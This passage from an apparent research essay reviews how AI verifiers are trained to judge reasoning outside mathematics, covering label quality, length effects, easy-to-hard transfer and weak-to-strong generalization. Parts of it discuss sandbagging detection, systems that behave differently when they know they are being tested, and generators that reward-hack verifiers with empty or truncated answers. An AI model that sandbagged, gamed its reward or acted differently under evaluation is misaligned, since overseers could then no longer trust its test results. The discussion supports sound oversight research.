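Training on mixed data teaches facts and styles of argument together, so this experiment can't show which of them the mathematics verifier lacked. The team came closer to an answer by repeating the training with Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, in place of a general Llama model. Both went through step training in mathematics and then training on the same multi-subject data, and the Qwen verifier did worse. The team attributes this to Qwen having too little knowledge of other subjects to make full use of the new data. That explanation fits the bottle case, but the two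 models differ in many other ways. The solutions also came from the same Llama model used to build the Llama verifier, which may have made them easier for that verifier to judge.

The most important comparison for the plan of training on mathematics and relying on transfer involves a general Llama model trained directly on the multi-subject data, without earlier step training in mathematics. It did worse in mathematics than the version with that earlier training, but about equally well in other subjects. *VersaPRM* presents this as evidence that exposure to mathematics helps a verifier learn from other subjects, but once a verifier had labelled solutions from those subjects, the earlier training made little difference outside mathematics.

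Training a verifier on multiple subjects may help even with a much stronger generator. When DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote 16 solutions to each law question, weighting votes by the multi-subject verifier's scores did slightly better than plain majority voting. This test covered only about 145 law questions, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

### Training on coherence

In *ContextPRM*, the conference version of the paper with the bottle case, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a verifier directly to judge whether one step follows from another, reasoning that this question is much the same in every subject. In nine subjects far from mathematics, their verifier improved on majority voting by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the multi-subject verifier and 0.5 for the mathematics verifiers. On the 1,309 questions in those subjects, those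 gains amount to roughly 85, 29 and 7 extra correct answers, so their verifier's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

This verifier reads only the question, the previous step and the current step, whereas an ordinary step verifier reads the whole solution up to the step it is scoring. The team also relabelled the 84,098 training solutions from *VersaPRM*, using GPT-4o-mini to find the first bad step under a standard that also rejects non sequiturs, misreadings of the question and irrelevant detours. GPT-4o-mini found an error in 24.67 per cent of the solutions that had previously counted as fully correct.

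Each change alone improved on the multi-subject verifier by only about a point outside mathematics. Together they gained 4.3 points there but lost 2.2 points in mathematics. When used for best-of-N without voting, the coherence-trained verifier beat majority voting by 6.3 points in the nine subjects. The mathematics verifiers had failed to beat majority voting in this test.

It is less clear that coherence produced the gain. The new standard still counts a factual error as a bad step, and many of the mistakes that the new verifier caught were factual. Two of the examples in *ContextPRM* contain mistakes that logic alone can't expose. In one, a solution claims that the body needs biotin for the beta-oxidation of fatty acids, but the official answer is riboflavin. The coherence-trained verifier scored the false claim 0.01, while the multi-subject one scored it 0.98. In the other, a solution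 misreports what a writer called Shapiro claims about drug use, and the scores were 0.04 and 0.88.

Training on one subject at a time gives better evidence that something general carries over. A verifier trained only on psychology solutions gained 3.6 points on average, and one trained only on philosophy gained 3.4. Training on physics alone gave 1.7 points, and history alone gave 1.2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on subjects rich in logic helps more than training on subjects rich in facts. But they seem to have grouped the subjects according to the results, since they count psychology and health as rich in logic even though their own examples from them include the vitamin question and one about the meaning of level 4 on a scale of cognitive functioning.

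Training on psychology solutions can't have taught the verifier tort law or biochemistry, so it must have taught it either to judge coherence or to use knowledge that the base model already had. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was probably trained on a good deal of text about vitamins. Verifier training may have taught it to use that knowledge when scoring, which would explain why training in one subject helps in others. It would also mean that the verifier can't recognise a false premise that its base model learned as fact.

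Lee and colleagues' results fit this second explanation. When they trained verifiers on a single subject instead of all 14, the ones that score directly became much worse, while the ones that write an assessment first became only slightly worse. Writing may help a model recall what it knows, so that it needs fewer labelled examples. But the outcome verifier that writes its assessment took 0.057 seconds per solution, over a hundred times as long as the one that scores directly.

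Even with the right knowledge, it can be hard to say where a legal argument goes wrong. These are the two verifiers' scores for the bottle solution:

| Step | Coherence-trained | Multi-subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question is whether the fan can recover damages from the man who punched him. | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The fan can't prove that this man caused the head injury. | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Therefore he can't recover damages from him. | 0.49 | 0.89 |
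| The answer is no, for lack of proof. | 0.11 | 0.93 |

*ContextPRM* counts this as a failure for both verifiers because it places the first error in the second step. But that step is true, since the fan can't prove who hit him. The solution first relies on the false rule at "therefore", where the coherence-trained verifier's score drops by half. Ranked by its lowest step score, the solution would get 0.11 from the coherence-trained verifier and 0.89 from the other. An unstated premise isn't written in any step, so two careful labellers could easily mark different steps as the first error.

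### Why long arguments are harder

Step verifiers lost their advantage over outcome verifiers even when Lee and colleagues trained both on all 14 subjects, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The team attributes much of the loss to the length of the solutions.

A step verifier can raise a false alarm at every step. If it wrongly rejects a sound step with probability *f*, independently each time, then a sound solution of *T* steps passes with probability

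$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-f)^T$$

| False alarms per step | 5 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 98% | 86% | 61% |
| 2% | 90% | 55% | 13% |
| 5% | 77% | 21% | 0.6% |

If a verifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of sound steps, a sound five-step solution passes 90 per cent of the time, but a sound 30-step solution passes only 55 per cent. To pass the longer one 90 per cent of the time, the verifier would have to wrongly flag only about 0.35 per cent of sound steps. False alarms are probably more common in an unfamiliar subject, so missing knowledge reduces accuracy more on long solutions.

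Real false alarms aren't fully independent. If an unusual writing style triggers most of them, some solutions will set off many and others none, and length will matter less than it does in the table. Length also matters less in best-of-N if the competing solutions are about equally long. The laboratory in the opening example has only one argument to score, so it can't benefit from such a comparison.

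Lee and colleagues prove a more general version of this. The idea is easiest to see when the score for a solution is the product of its step scores. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the errors in the step scores add up. If the error at step *t* is *εₜ*, and the errors are independent with mean zero and variance *σ²*, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\right)^2\right] = T\sigma^2$$

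The theorem assumes that the average variance per step stays above some minimum, and it allows limited correlation between errors at different steps. Under these assumptions, the expected squared error in a step verifier's log score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. If the step verifier writes an assessment, random variation in the writing adds further error at each step. An outcome verifier's error stays below a constant that doesn't depend on length. That result depends on an assumption about how much the error varies, so only measurement can show whether real outcome verifiers stay accurate on long arguments.

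The measurements partly support the theorem. The team sorted solutions into eight groups by length, from one or two steps up to 162, and both kinds of step verifier fell behind the outcome verifiers as solutions got longer. Across subjects, the step verifier that writes an assessment gained less over majority voting where solutions were longer, with a correlation of −0.608. The correlation was close to zero (−0.058) for the step verifier that scores directly, and positive (0.316 and 0.399) for the two outcome verifiers. Only the −0.608 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, which with 14 subjects requires a correlation beyond about 0.53 in either direction.

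Even that result may have another cause. To train the verifiers that write assessments, Lee and colleagues had a language model write sample assessments and kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. For the step verifier, every mark up to the first error had to match, and assessments of long solutions seldom passed. This left the step verifier with 94,156 training examples, compared with 171,780 for the outcome verifier. The step verifier's examples were also shorter on average than the solutions in the test, and it tended to gain less in subjects where this length mismatch was greater (correlation −0.625). With so few subjects, the effect of this filter is hard to separate from that of accumulating errors.

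Step verifiers also have trouble with solutions in which a mistake is later corrected. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people marked the first error, 15.3 per cent contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer, and step verifiers did particularly badly on these. Their training treats everything after the first error as wrong, so they never learn to recognise a later correction. With larger base models, outcome verifiers got better on such solutions and step verifiers got worse.

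The outcome verifiers must have used the reasoning to some extent, rather than simply memorising the answers, because their performance fell sharply when the team replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions.

Not all of those 15.3 per cent really recover. Some may reach the right answer because two errors cancel out, or because the bad step didn't matter. The test counts only the final answer, so it rewards a verifier for accepting all of them. In a safety argument, the verifier would be correct to reject those that were right only by luck.

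### Which repairs need an answer key

Training verifiers on more subjects restores much of the accuracy they lose outside mathematics, and outcome verifiers seem to work better on long solutions. Both approaches used known answers during training.

*VersaPRM* used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label solutions by looking for the first bad step in each. The model's instructions included the reference answer and definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps. The team checked the labels by hand on 30 questions, using one approved and two rejected solutions for each, and agreed with 83 per cent of the approvals and 70 per cent of the rejections. When the team removed both the reference answer and the definitions from the instructions, agreement fell to 7 per cent for the solutions originally approved, but only to 62 per cent for those originally rejected.

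Agreement on the approved solutions fell from 25 out of 30 to 2 out of 30, a drop far too large to be due to chance, even in such a small sample. People had judged 25 of these solutions sound, so the labeller must have rejected at least 23 sound solutions once it lost its extra information.

But the experiment removed both the answer key and the definitions, so it can't show how much the answer key alone helped. Under the definitions, the labeller had to accept steps that are correct but add little. Without them, it may have become too strict, and an overly strict labeller would still agree with most of the original rejections, as this one did. Better instructions might fix part of the problem without an answer key.

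The definitions would also cause problems in a safety argument. Under them, labellers mark a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort. The claim that conversations after release will resemble the tests would take that much effort to check, so labellers would have to mark it as bad even if it were true.

Even with the reference answers, the team estimates that only about 75 per cent of the solutions have correct labels. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by flipping some of the human labels in mathematics, and found that step verifiers that score directly are highly sensitive to them.

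*ContextPRM* doesn't state whether GPT-4o-mini saw the reference answers when it relabelled the solutions. The results suggest that it saw either the answers or the old labels, which the first labeller had produced with the answers in view. GPT-4o-mini found an error at the same step or earlier in 97 per cent of the 47,163 solutions marked wrong in the old labels, and it passed about three-quarters of those marked correct. A labeller with no help would probably have accepted many more wrong solutions, like the one about the bottle.

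The outcome verifiers depend more obviously on the answer key, since all their labels come from it. For the version that writes an assessment, Lee and colleagues used the known answer again to discard every sample assessment that reached the wrong verdict.

All these verifiers need reference answers only during training, so the same repairs should work in any subject with enough exam questions. But nobody has a collection of solved problems on whether tests of an AI system predicted its behaviour after release. Written marking criteria can replace reference answers on some tasks, and researchers have also proposed ways to train verifiers without collecting answers.

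### Labels from a model's own probabilities

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train a step verifier without step labels or reference answers. They give a general language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a solution with a plus or minus sign after each step, and read off the probability that the model assigns to each sign. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step *t*, then the score for a first error at step *j* is

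$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

In the solution from the opening section, the second step adds the discount instead of subtracting it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives the three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 for a plus. The probability that the first error is at the second step is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The probability is 0.10 for the first step, 0.11 for the third and 0.16 for no error, so the model correctly rates the second step as the most likely place for the first error.

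Judging solutions one at a time is not very reliable, so the team puts about 13 marked solutions into one sequence, where the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. It then trains a verifier to propose the marks with the highest joint score. This score tends to be highest for uniform answers, such as finding no error in any solution. To prevent this, the team applies a penalty when more than about three-quarters of a batch have either no error or an error in the first step. This builds in an assumption about how often solutions are sound. If a strong generator were right nine times out of ten, a verifier that marked its solutions correctly would be penalised.

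On ProcessBench, the trained verifier was more accurate than the same base model judging each solution separately. Each cell shows the base model's accuracy, then the trained verifier's, in per cent.

| Mathematics problems | Locates the first error in a flawed solution | Passes a sound solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school level) | 37 → 44 | 75 → 89 |
| MATH (competition level) | 33 → 41 | 61 → 72 |
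| OlympiadBench | 22 → 35 | 46 → 55 |
| Omni-MATH | 19 → 34 | 44 → 48 |

The improvement is consistent, but on the two hardest sets the verifier still failed to locate about two-thirds of the errors, and on Omni-MATH it rejected more than half of the sound solutions. These error rates are too high for a laboratory to rely on its verdicts.

Gadetsky and colleagues also compared the unsupervised verifier with a supervised one that had the same base model and the same solutions but learnt from human step labels. When each verifier chose the best of eight solutions, the unsupervised one averaged 60.1 per cent over three mathematics benchmarks and the supervised one 60.0. This is little evidence about the value of labels, because all ten verifiers in the comparison scored between 60.0 and 60.8, while a perfect choice would have scored 69.1.

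The team also used the verifiers' scores to train generators, with more distinctive results. One small generator averaged about 4 points more when rewarded by the unsupervised verifier than when rewarded for correct final answers. Training with the supervised twin soon collapsed into empty or nonsensical responses that earned high scores. The unsupervised verifier had a milder weakness. One of the three generators trained on it learnt to write a single correct opening step and stop, which could earn a score of 0.98. The team then used ordinary supervised training to make another verifier from the unsupervised one's labels, and this also avoided the empty responses. The difference therefore seems to come mainly from the labels, not the training method.

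All of these experiments were in mathematics, and the researchers evaluated them with answer keys. The method also depends on what the base model has already learned. Gadetsky and colleagues stress that Qwen's earlier training included no step labels, but it may well have included many solved mathematics problems. A model might not be as well prepared for a subject without solved problems.

Joint scoring also would not necessarily correct a false premise. If a base model had learned the false rule that a defendant is responsible only for the blows he struck himself, marks that agree with the rule would get high scores on every similar case. The verifier would then learn to apply the mistake more consistently.

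### Programs that produce their own answers

Another way to avoid collecting answers is to build cases that are true or false by design. *VersaPRM* tried a modest version of this, using a language model to introduce errors into steps of sound solutions, such as false facts, contradictions and misreadings of the question. Adding the resulting 73,829 errors to the training data didn't significantly improve the verifier. The method also relied on an answer key to help identify the sound solutions it started from.

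*Foundation Models for Oversight*, by the research organisation Transluce, proposes a much larger project: training an AI assistant that can answer questions about another AI model, such as whether it has an objective it wouldn't admit to. In *Oversight Foundation Models*, a talk on the same idea, Steinhardt (2026) presents such assistants as a response to AI behaviour that has become too complex for people to judge reliably.

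The proposal turns questions of this kind into programs that run experiments. One such program checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It takes a description of a type of task and has one language model write 20 tasks that fit it. It gives each task to the model under study twice, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once unlabeled. Another language model rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10. The program then reports whether the average rating was more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

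The assistant learns to predict some of a program's outputs from the others. For example, it might be told only that the gap was larger than 1.5 and have to predict the type of task. If it learns to do this well, people can ask it where the model sandbags, then run the program to check. Transluce envisions about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, which would yield roughly a trillion tokens of training data. Many of the programs would be adapted from experiments in published papers. Transluce argues that the data can never be wrong because the outputs come from running the programs.

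It can't be wrong about what the program returned. But in the sandbagging example, the program returns the difference between two sets of ratings by Qwen3-32B. For that difference to be evidence of sandbagging, Qwen must be a good judge of skill, and the label must resemble the cues that a model would notice in a real test. Running the program can't settle either point. Transluce acknowledges that language-model judges are a cheap proxy for human judgement, and it wants people to examine the code and the data. Those people would still need to decide, without an answer key, whether the program measures what they care about.

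A program could test whether the laboratory's new system behaves differently when a conversation looks like a test, which would be more informative than arguing about it. But the program couldn't sample the conversations that people will have with the system after release.

Transluce has set out what it hopes to see at each stage, starting with single tasks and about 10,000 training examples. Later stages would test whether training on some tasks helps with others, and eventually whether the assistant can handle tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. These are predictions, and the proposal's long example of the assistant at work is imagined, so the proposal doesn't yet include any measurement of how accurate such an assistant would be.

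A reader of *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, an earlier post about Transluce's plans, asked in a comment how to train an overseer for tasks that are no longer easy to verify, such as detecting cheating in code when the cheating is subtle enough to fool expert programmers. A program can include a language-model judge that looks for such cheating, but the judge may miss it too, and the assistant would then learn to predict the judge's mistakes.

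## Does a verifier trained on easy problems work on hard ones?

Even in mathematics, labels are scarce for hard problems. People can label only the solutions they can check, and automatic Monte Carlo labelling needs a generator that sometimes reaches the known answer. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, warn that on complex problems the generator may never reach it. Their method keeps sampling until each generator has reached the answer at least ten times. Where neither kind of label is available, a laboratory would have to train its verifier on easier problems and rely on easy-to-hard transfer.

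### From levels 1–3 to levels 4–5

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the main argument for expecting a verifier trained on easy problems to work on hard ones. Generators that learn by imitating solutions to easy problems often do badly on hard ones. But evaluating a solution is easier than producing one, so a verifier trained on the same easy problems may stay useful on problems that are too hard for the generator. Developers could then use its scores to pick out good solutions to hard problems, or as the reward for training a generator to find them. The argument assumes that the labels on easy problems are reliable, whereas weak-to-strong training starts from faulty ones.

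The team tested this on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They trained the verifiers only on levels 1 to 3. The generators were the 7 and 34 billion parameter versions of Llemma, an open mathematics model, and their training also included solutions only from those easier levels.

Weighting votes by the verifiers' scores consistently beat plain majority voting, and by more on levels 4 and 5 than on the easier levels. With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34B generator solved 52.5 per cent of MATH500, a test set of 500 problems from all five levels. With plain majority voting over 256 solutions, it solved 43.4 or 46.0 per cent, depending on the training data. Best-of-N, which is closer to the laboratory's situation, did only about as well as majority voting.

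Sun and colleagues also used the verifiers to train the 7B generator by reinforcement learning, which produced their other headline result, 34.0 per cent on MATH500. They used two methods: PPO, which rewards solutions as the generator produces them, and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse solutions. The percentages imply that the test had 238 easier and 262 harder problems, so the last column gives the result as a count.

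| Training of the 7B generator | Levels 1–3 (%) | Levels 4–5 (%) | All (%) | Hard problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of easy solutions | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 | 39 |
| PPO on easy problems, answer key only | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 | 40 |
| PPO on all problems, answer key only | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 | 35 |
| PPO on all problems, verifier plus key for easy ones | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 | 42 |
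| DPO on easy problems, verifier plus key | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 | 42 |
| DPO on all problems, verifier plus key for easy ones | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 | 28 |

The generators that reached 34.0 per cent solved 26 more problems than imitation alone, 23 of them easy and three hard. A gain of three in 262 could well be chance. One of the two runs that reached 34.0 per cent trained only on easy problems, so its verifier never scored a hard one. Adding hard problems to that run cut the number of hard problems solved from 42 to 28.

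The PPO results are more favourable. Training with the verifier's scores on hard problems led to 42 correct answers on hard problems, compared with 35 when rewards were based on the true answers at every difficulty level. With a second set of training data, the counts were 39 and 28. But in both cases, PPO on easy problems alone, without the verifier, came within two correct answers of the verifier's result on hard problems.

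The reinforcement learning also made some use of answers to the hard problems, even though those answers were supposed to be unavailable. The team chose which version of each generator to keep by its accuracy on 500 validation problems drawn from all five difficulty levels. A laboratory without answers to its hard problems couldn't choose this way.

### Why the verifiers carried over

The gains from weighted voting are better evidence of transfer, and one of the team's examples suggests where they come from. The problem is to find the length of a hallway that a robot travels in 90 seconds, given that it takes 2.5 hours to travel 1 kilometre at the same speed. The most common answer was 36 metres, with 139 votes, from solutions that mixed up hours and seconds. The correct answer, 10 metres, had 99 votes. The verifier gave the solutions with the unit error low scores, so 10 metres won the weighted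 vote by 23.7 to 11.3.

This problem is level 5 in MATH, but spotting the mistake takes no advanced mathematics. Many hard problems are hard because the right sequence of steps is difficult to find, though the steps themselves also occur in easy problems. A verifier that has learnt to recognise sound steps can therefore judge a solution it could not have found. This seems to apply to outcome verifiers as well. Sun and colleagues found that their outcome verifier agreed more often with the step verifier than with the answer key it was trained on, which suggests that it had picked up signs of sound reasoning while learning to predict answers.

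This wouldn't help with problems that need an unfamiliar kind of step. The verifiers generalized best in algebra and precalculus and worst in counting and probability, perhaps because a counting argument can count the wrong things even when every calculation in it is correct.

The comparison with generators is less clear than it first appears. Among 7B generators that learnt by imitation, those trained on easy problems solved 12.2 per cent of the hard ones, those trained on all levels 9.9 per cent, and those trained on hard problems alone 13.0 per cent. Leaving out the hard examples therefore made little difference, and the generators did poorly on hard problems whatever they had trained on. The verifier's larger gains on hard problems may also reflect greater room for improvement, because voting already gets many of the easy ones right.

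An outcome verifier for code, trained only on introductory problems, also transferred to harder ones. When the 34B version chose from 16 programs per problem, it picked a correct one for 32 of 300 interview-level problems and 3 of 100 competition problems. Generating a single program per problem solved 10 and none, respectively. The generator had produced at least one correct program for about 55 of the interview problems and 8 of the competition problems, so the verifier often failed to pick a correct program when one was available.

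A verifier can improve a vote without being a good judge of single solutions. Sun and colleagues tested their 7B verifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to MATH500 problems, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The step verifier classified 63.5 per cent correctly, and the best verifier, trained on both steps and outcomes, 74.4 per cent.

### Larger gaps in difficulty

Levels 4 and 5 of MATH are only a little harder than level 3. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, tested a larger gap in difficulty. They trained a verifier on school problems (GSM8K) or MATH500 and tested it on the olympiad-level problems in OlympiadBench. The verifier reads the generator's hidden states, the numbers a model computes as it writes, instead of the finished text. It has only about 2 million parameters and learns from whether final answers were right.

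With no training on olympiad problems, the verifier chose among eight solutions better than a text-reading verifier with 55 million parameters, for all four generator sizes tested. It also nearly matched Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, which is thousands of times larger. But the solutions all these verifiers chose were far worse than the best available, and in many cases the verifier chose a wrong solution when one of the eight was correct.

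Scoring close to other verifiers on this benchmark is weak evidence that a verifier's skill has transferred. Even after training on OlympiadBench itself, Li and Zhu's verifier beat the best of several crude rules by only 0.6 to 1.6 points. One of those rules was to keep the solution the generator had rated most probable. A verifier trained on easier problems could therefore lose most of its ability to judge solutions in the transfer and still score close to one trained on OlympiadBench.

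Tests of error-finding show a clearer decline. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that existing step verifiers typically failed to generalise to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. Poor labels may explain part of this, because several of the verifiers were trained on Monte Carlo labels. But a verifier trained on PRM800K, which has human-labelled solutions to MATH problems, also did worse on harder problems. The table combines that verifier's results, from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, with *ProcessBench*'s statistics on the solutions.

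| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier locates the first error in a flawed solution (%) | 53.1 | 48.0 | 35.7 | 29.8 |
| Verifier passes a sound solution (%) | 95.3 | 90.1 | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| Solutions with the right answer that contain an error (%) | 3.5 | 18.8 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
| First three experts agree about a flawed solution (%) | 66.7 | 59.4 | 52.8 | 47.8 |

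The verifier located a share of errors more than a third lower on the harder Omni-MATH problems than on MATH, but it passed nearly as many error-free solutions. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which gives no credit when the verifier rejects a flawed solution at the wrong step. Harder problems have longer solutions, so the verifier has more steps to choose from.

The bottom two rows concern the answer key. On Omni-MATH, more than half of the solutions with the right answer contained an error, so a right answer is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. Human labels also became less certain on harder problems. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, but they hesitated so much over these problems that the team gave them reference solutions. Even then, the team discarded about 30 per cent of all solutions, mostly because too few experts agreed.

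Strong general models do much better on the same problems. The benchmark's overall score is the harmonic mean of the first two rows, which gives the PRM800K verifier 50.7 on OlympiadBench and 44.3 on Omni-MATH. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports 77.7 and 76.6 for R1-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model given only instructions to find the first bad step. Its training probably included plenty of hard mathematics, so its success isn't evidence of transfer from easy problems. Results also depended heavily on the prompt. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, scored 69.0 on Omni-MATH with one prompt and 36.6 with another.

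In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) dispute the optimistic reading of Sun and colleagues' work. They argue that splitting problems into easy and hard is too coarse, and that human difficulty ratings are a poor guide to how hard a problem is for models. In MATH, for instance, the number of reasoning steps in a solution barely correlated with difficulty for models (−0.08).

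They measured difficulty from the recorded answers of thousands of language models, using a method from educational testing. If a model has ability $\theta$ and a problem has difficulty $\beta$, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

A model gets half of the problems right when its ability equals their difficulty, and 12 per cent when its ability falls two units short. The team sorted each of six benchmarks into ten bins by difficulty, trained seven models on one bin at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on neighbouring bins and less as the gap in difficulty grew. Over large gaps, it sometimes made models worse. On MMLU-Pro, models trained on the easiest bin quickly got worse at problems from the middle of the range upwards.

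But these models were generators trained by imitation, which Sun and colleagues had already described as a weak method for easy-to-hard transfer. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) similarly reports that training on easy problems improved results on hard ones with every method tested except plain imitation. The bins were also small, at about 130 problems each for GSM8K. The criticism of human grades also has limited force here, because the 7B Llemma generator solved 44 per cent of problems at levels 1 to 3 and 15 per cent at levels 4 and 5, so those grades did track how hard the problems were for the model.

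The criticism of coarse splits applies to verifiers too. A test of one small step in difficulty can't show how far transfer extends, and the ProcessBench results suggest that transfer weakens within two or three steps. The generator also often changes along with the problems. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats the two changes as separate difficulties for a verifier, since different models write different steps for the same question. A laboratory would face both at once because it would use its newest generators for its hardest work.

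### The same accuracy means less on hard problems

Suppose a verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones, on both easy and hard problems. Its acceptances would still be less trustworthy on hard problems, because a smaller share of the generator's solutions to them would be correct.

If half of 1,000 solutions are correct, the verifier accepts 450 correct ones and 50 wrong ones, so 90 per cent of the accepted work is correct. If only one in twenty is correct, it accepts 45 of the 50 correct solutions and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 32 per cent of the accepted work is then correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of solutions is correct, and the verifier accepts a share $t$ of the correct ones and $f$ of the wrong ones,

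$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Real verifiers can be much worse than this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a language model that accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong solutions on MATH500 and rejected 16.2 per cent of correct ones. The table shows the share of accepted work that is correct, assuming neither verifier's accuracy changes. The middle row roughly matches the rate at which the 7B Llemma generator solved level 4 and 5 problems.

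| Share of solutions that are correct | Accepts 90% of correct, 10% of wrong | Accepts 83.8% of correct, 33.6% of wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | 71% |
| 15% | 61% | 31% |
| 5% | 32% | 12% |

In the bottom row, a verifier that accepts 90 per cent of correct solutions can accept at most about 0.5 per cent of wrong ones if 90 per cent of the solutions it accepts are to be correct. AUROC doesn't reflect this requirement, because it doesn't depend on how common correct solutions are.

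The laboratory's score of 0.93 has the same weakness. Suppose that half the solutions in the verifier's training set were correct, and that 93 per cent of those with this score were correct. If only one in twenty safety arguments of this kind is sound, and the verifier is just as good at telling sound ones from unsound ones, the same score means a 41 per cent chance that the argument is sound. If the generator is nearly always right, the chance is higher than 93 per cent. The laboratory doesn't know which case applies, because it would need an answer key to estimate the share of sound arguments.

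Assuming that a verifier stays equally accurate on hard problems is also generous. *Checking the Checkers* reports that general language models lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy on hard items, and the best systems lose about 8. The harm depends on which errors become more common. If the verifier in the 32 per cent case accepted only 60 per cent of correct solutions, the share of accepted work that is correct would fall to 24 per cent. If it instead accepted 30 per cent of wrong solutions, that share would fall to 14 per cent.

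Studies disagree on whether verifiers that fail on hard problems mostly reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that difficulty mainly made language models reject correct answers, with no consistent effect on how well they caught wrong ones. The models tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and in 39.1 per cent of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, their own answer contained a mistake. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which had models check their own answers to questions about medical images, found that they mostly erred by accepting wrong answers, which is more dangerous. The odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The PRM800K verifier's results in mathematics look more like this second pattern, since its ability to find errors fell more than its ability to recognise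 sound work.

### From harder to uncheckable

Difficulty and checkability can vary separately, but the plan often treats uncheckable work as simply harder than checkable work, as if policy questions came after olympiad problems on a single scale of difficulty.

| | Answer key | No answer key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | The price of a £15 ticket after a 20 per cent discount | Whether a reply to a complaint is polite |
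| Hard | An olympiad problem with a numerical answer | Whether conversations after release will resemble the tests |

All the experiments above are in the left-hand column. School and olympiad problems share a subject and rules of inference, and both have answer keys, but the release decision may differ from them in all three respects.

The change in the rules of inference is the easiest to overlook. In mathematics, a valid proof stays valid whatever anyone learns later. In the laboratory's argument, 3,000 conversations without misbehaviour are good evidence that the system rarely misbehaves, but much weaker evidence if the system can tell when it is being tested. To find this weakness, a verifier has to think of a fact the argument leaves out, because reading the step from the data to the conclusion reveals no mistake. This can take as much skill as writing the argument. *A Mathematical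 Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) similarly distinguishes false claims that break a rule of arithmetic or a formal specification, which are easy to catch, from those that take essentially the same expertise to detect as to answer the question correctly.

The best reply is that a verifier judges solutions without seeing the answer key. Sun and colleagues trained verifiers only on problems from levels 1 to 3, and the verifiers' scores still improved voting on levels 4 and 5. If a verifier has learnt to judge steps, the lack of an answer key prevents us from measuring its accuracy but doesn't reduce it. Long arguments of every kind also contain many ordinary steps, and finding an error in one is useful even if the verifier can't judge the harder steps.

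*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some support from open-ended problems at the frontier of mathematics. Three models checked their own solutions and, measured against human annotations, consistently judged more steps correctly than they had written correctly. The result is modest because a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures. Scoring higher at judging means only that the models caught more bad steps than they rejected good ones.

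The reply is right that a missing answer key doesn't itself make a verifier worse. But tasks usually lack a key for a reason, such as a dispute about what counts as good evidence or a premise that only future events can test, and that reason can also make the steps harder to judge. Results from *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* suggest that a change in the kind of task can matter more than a change in difficulty. Models trained on easier versions of a task improved on harder ones, but transfer was close to zero or even negative when the same procedure appeared in a different form. Those models were generators, so the result may not hold for verifiers.

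Easy tasks without an answer key may be a better starting point for the release decision than hard mathematics. Leike and Clymer propose something closer to this. Such tasks would at least train a verifier to weigh evidence about the world, though the labels would come from human judgement.

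## Can a strong verifier learn the truth from weak labels?

People who grade safety arguments will sometimes approve bad ones, and a verifier trained on their grades could learn to approve the same bad arguments. Leike's version of the plan depends on the verifier becoming a better judge than its graders.

### Drawing out what a model already represents

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) gave the main reason to think a strong verifier can learn the truth from weak labels. They argue that a model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether a piece of code does what the user asked. People's labels then only have to indicate which of the many things the model represents it should report, rather than teach it what good code is. Labels with some mistakes may be enough for that.

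The team, at OpenAI, tested this with small models in place of human graders. Each experiment had four steps:

1. Train a small model, the weak supervisor, on part of a dataset with true labels.
2. Let it label another part, mistakes included.
3. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
4. Train a second copy of the large model on the true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three accuracies:

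$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

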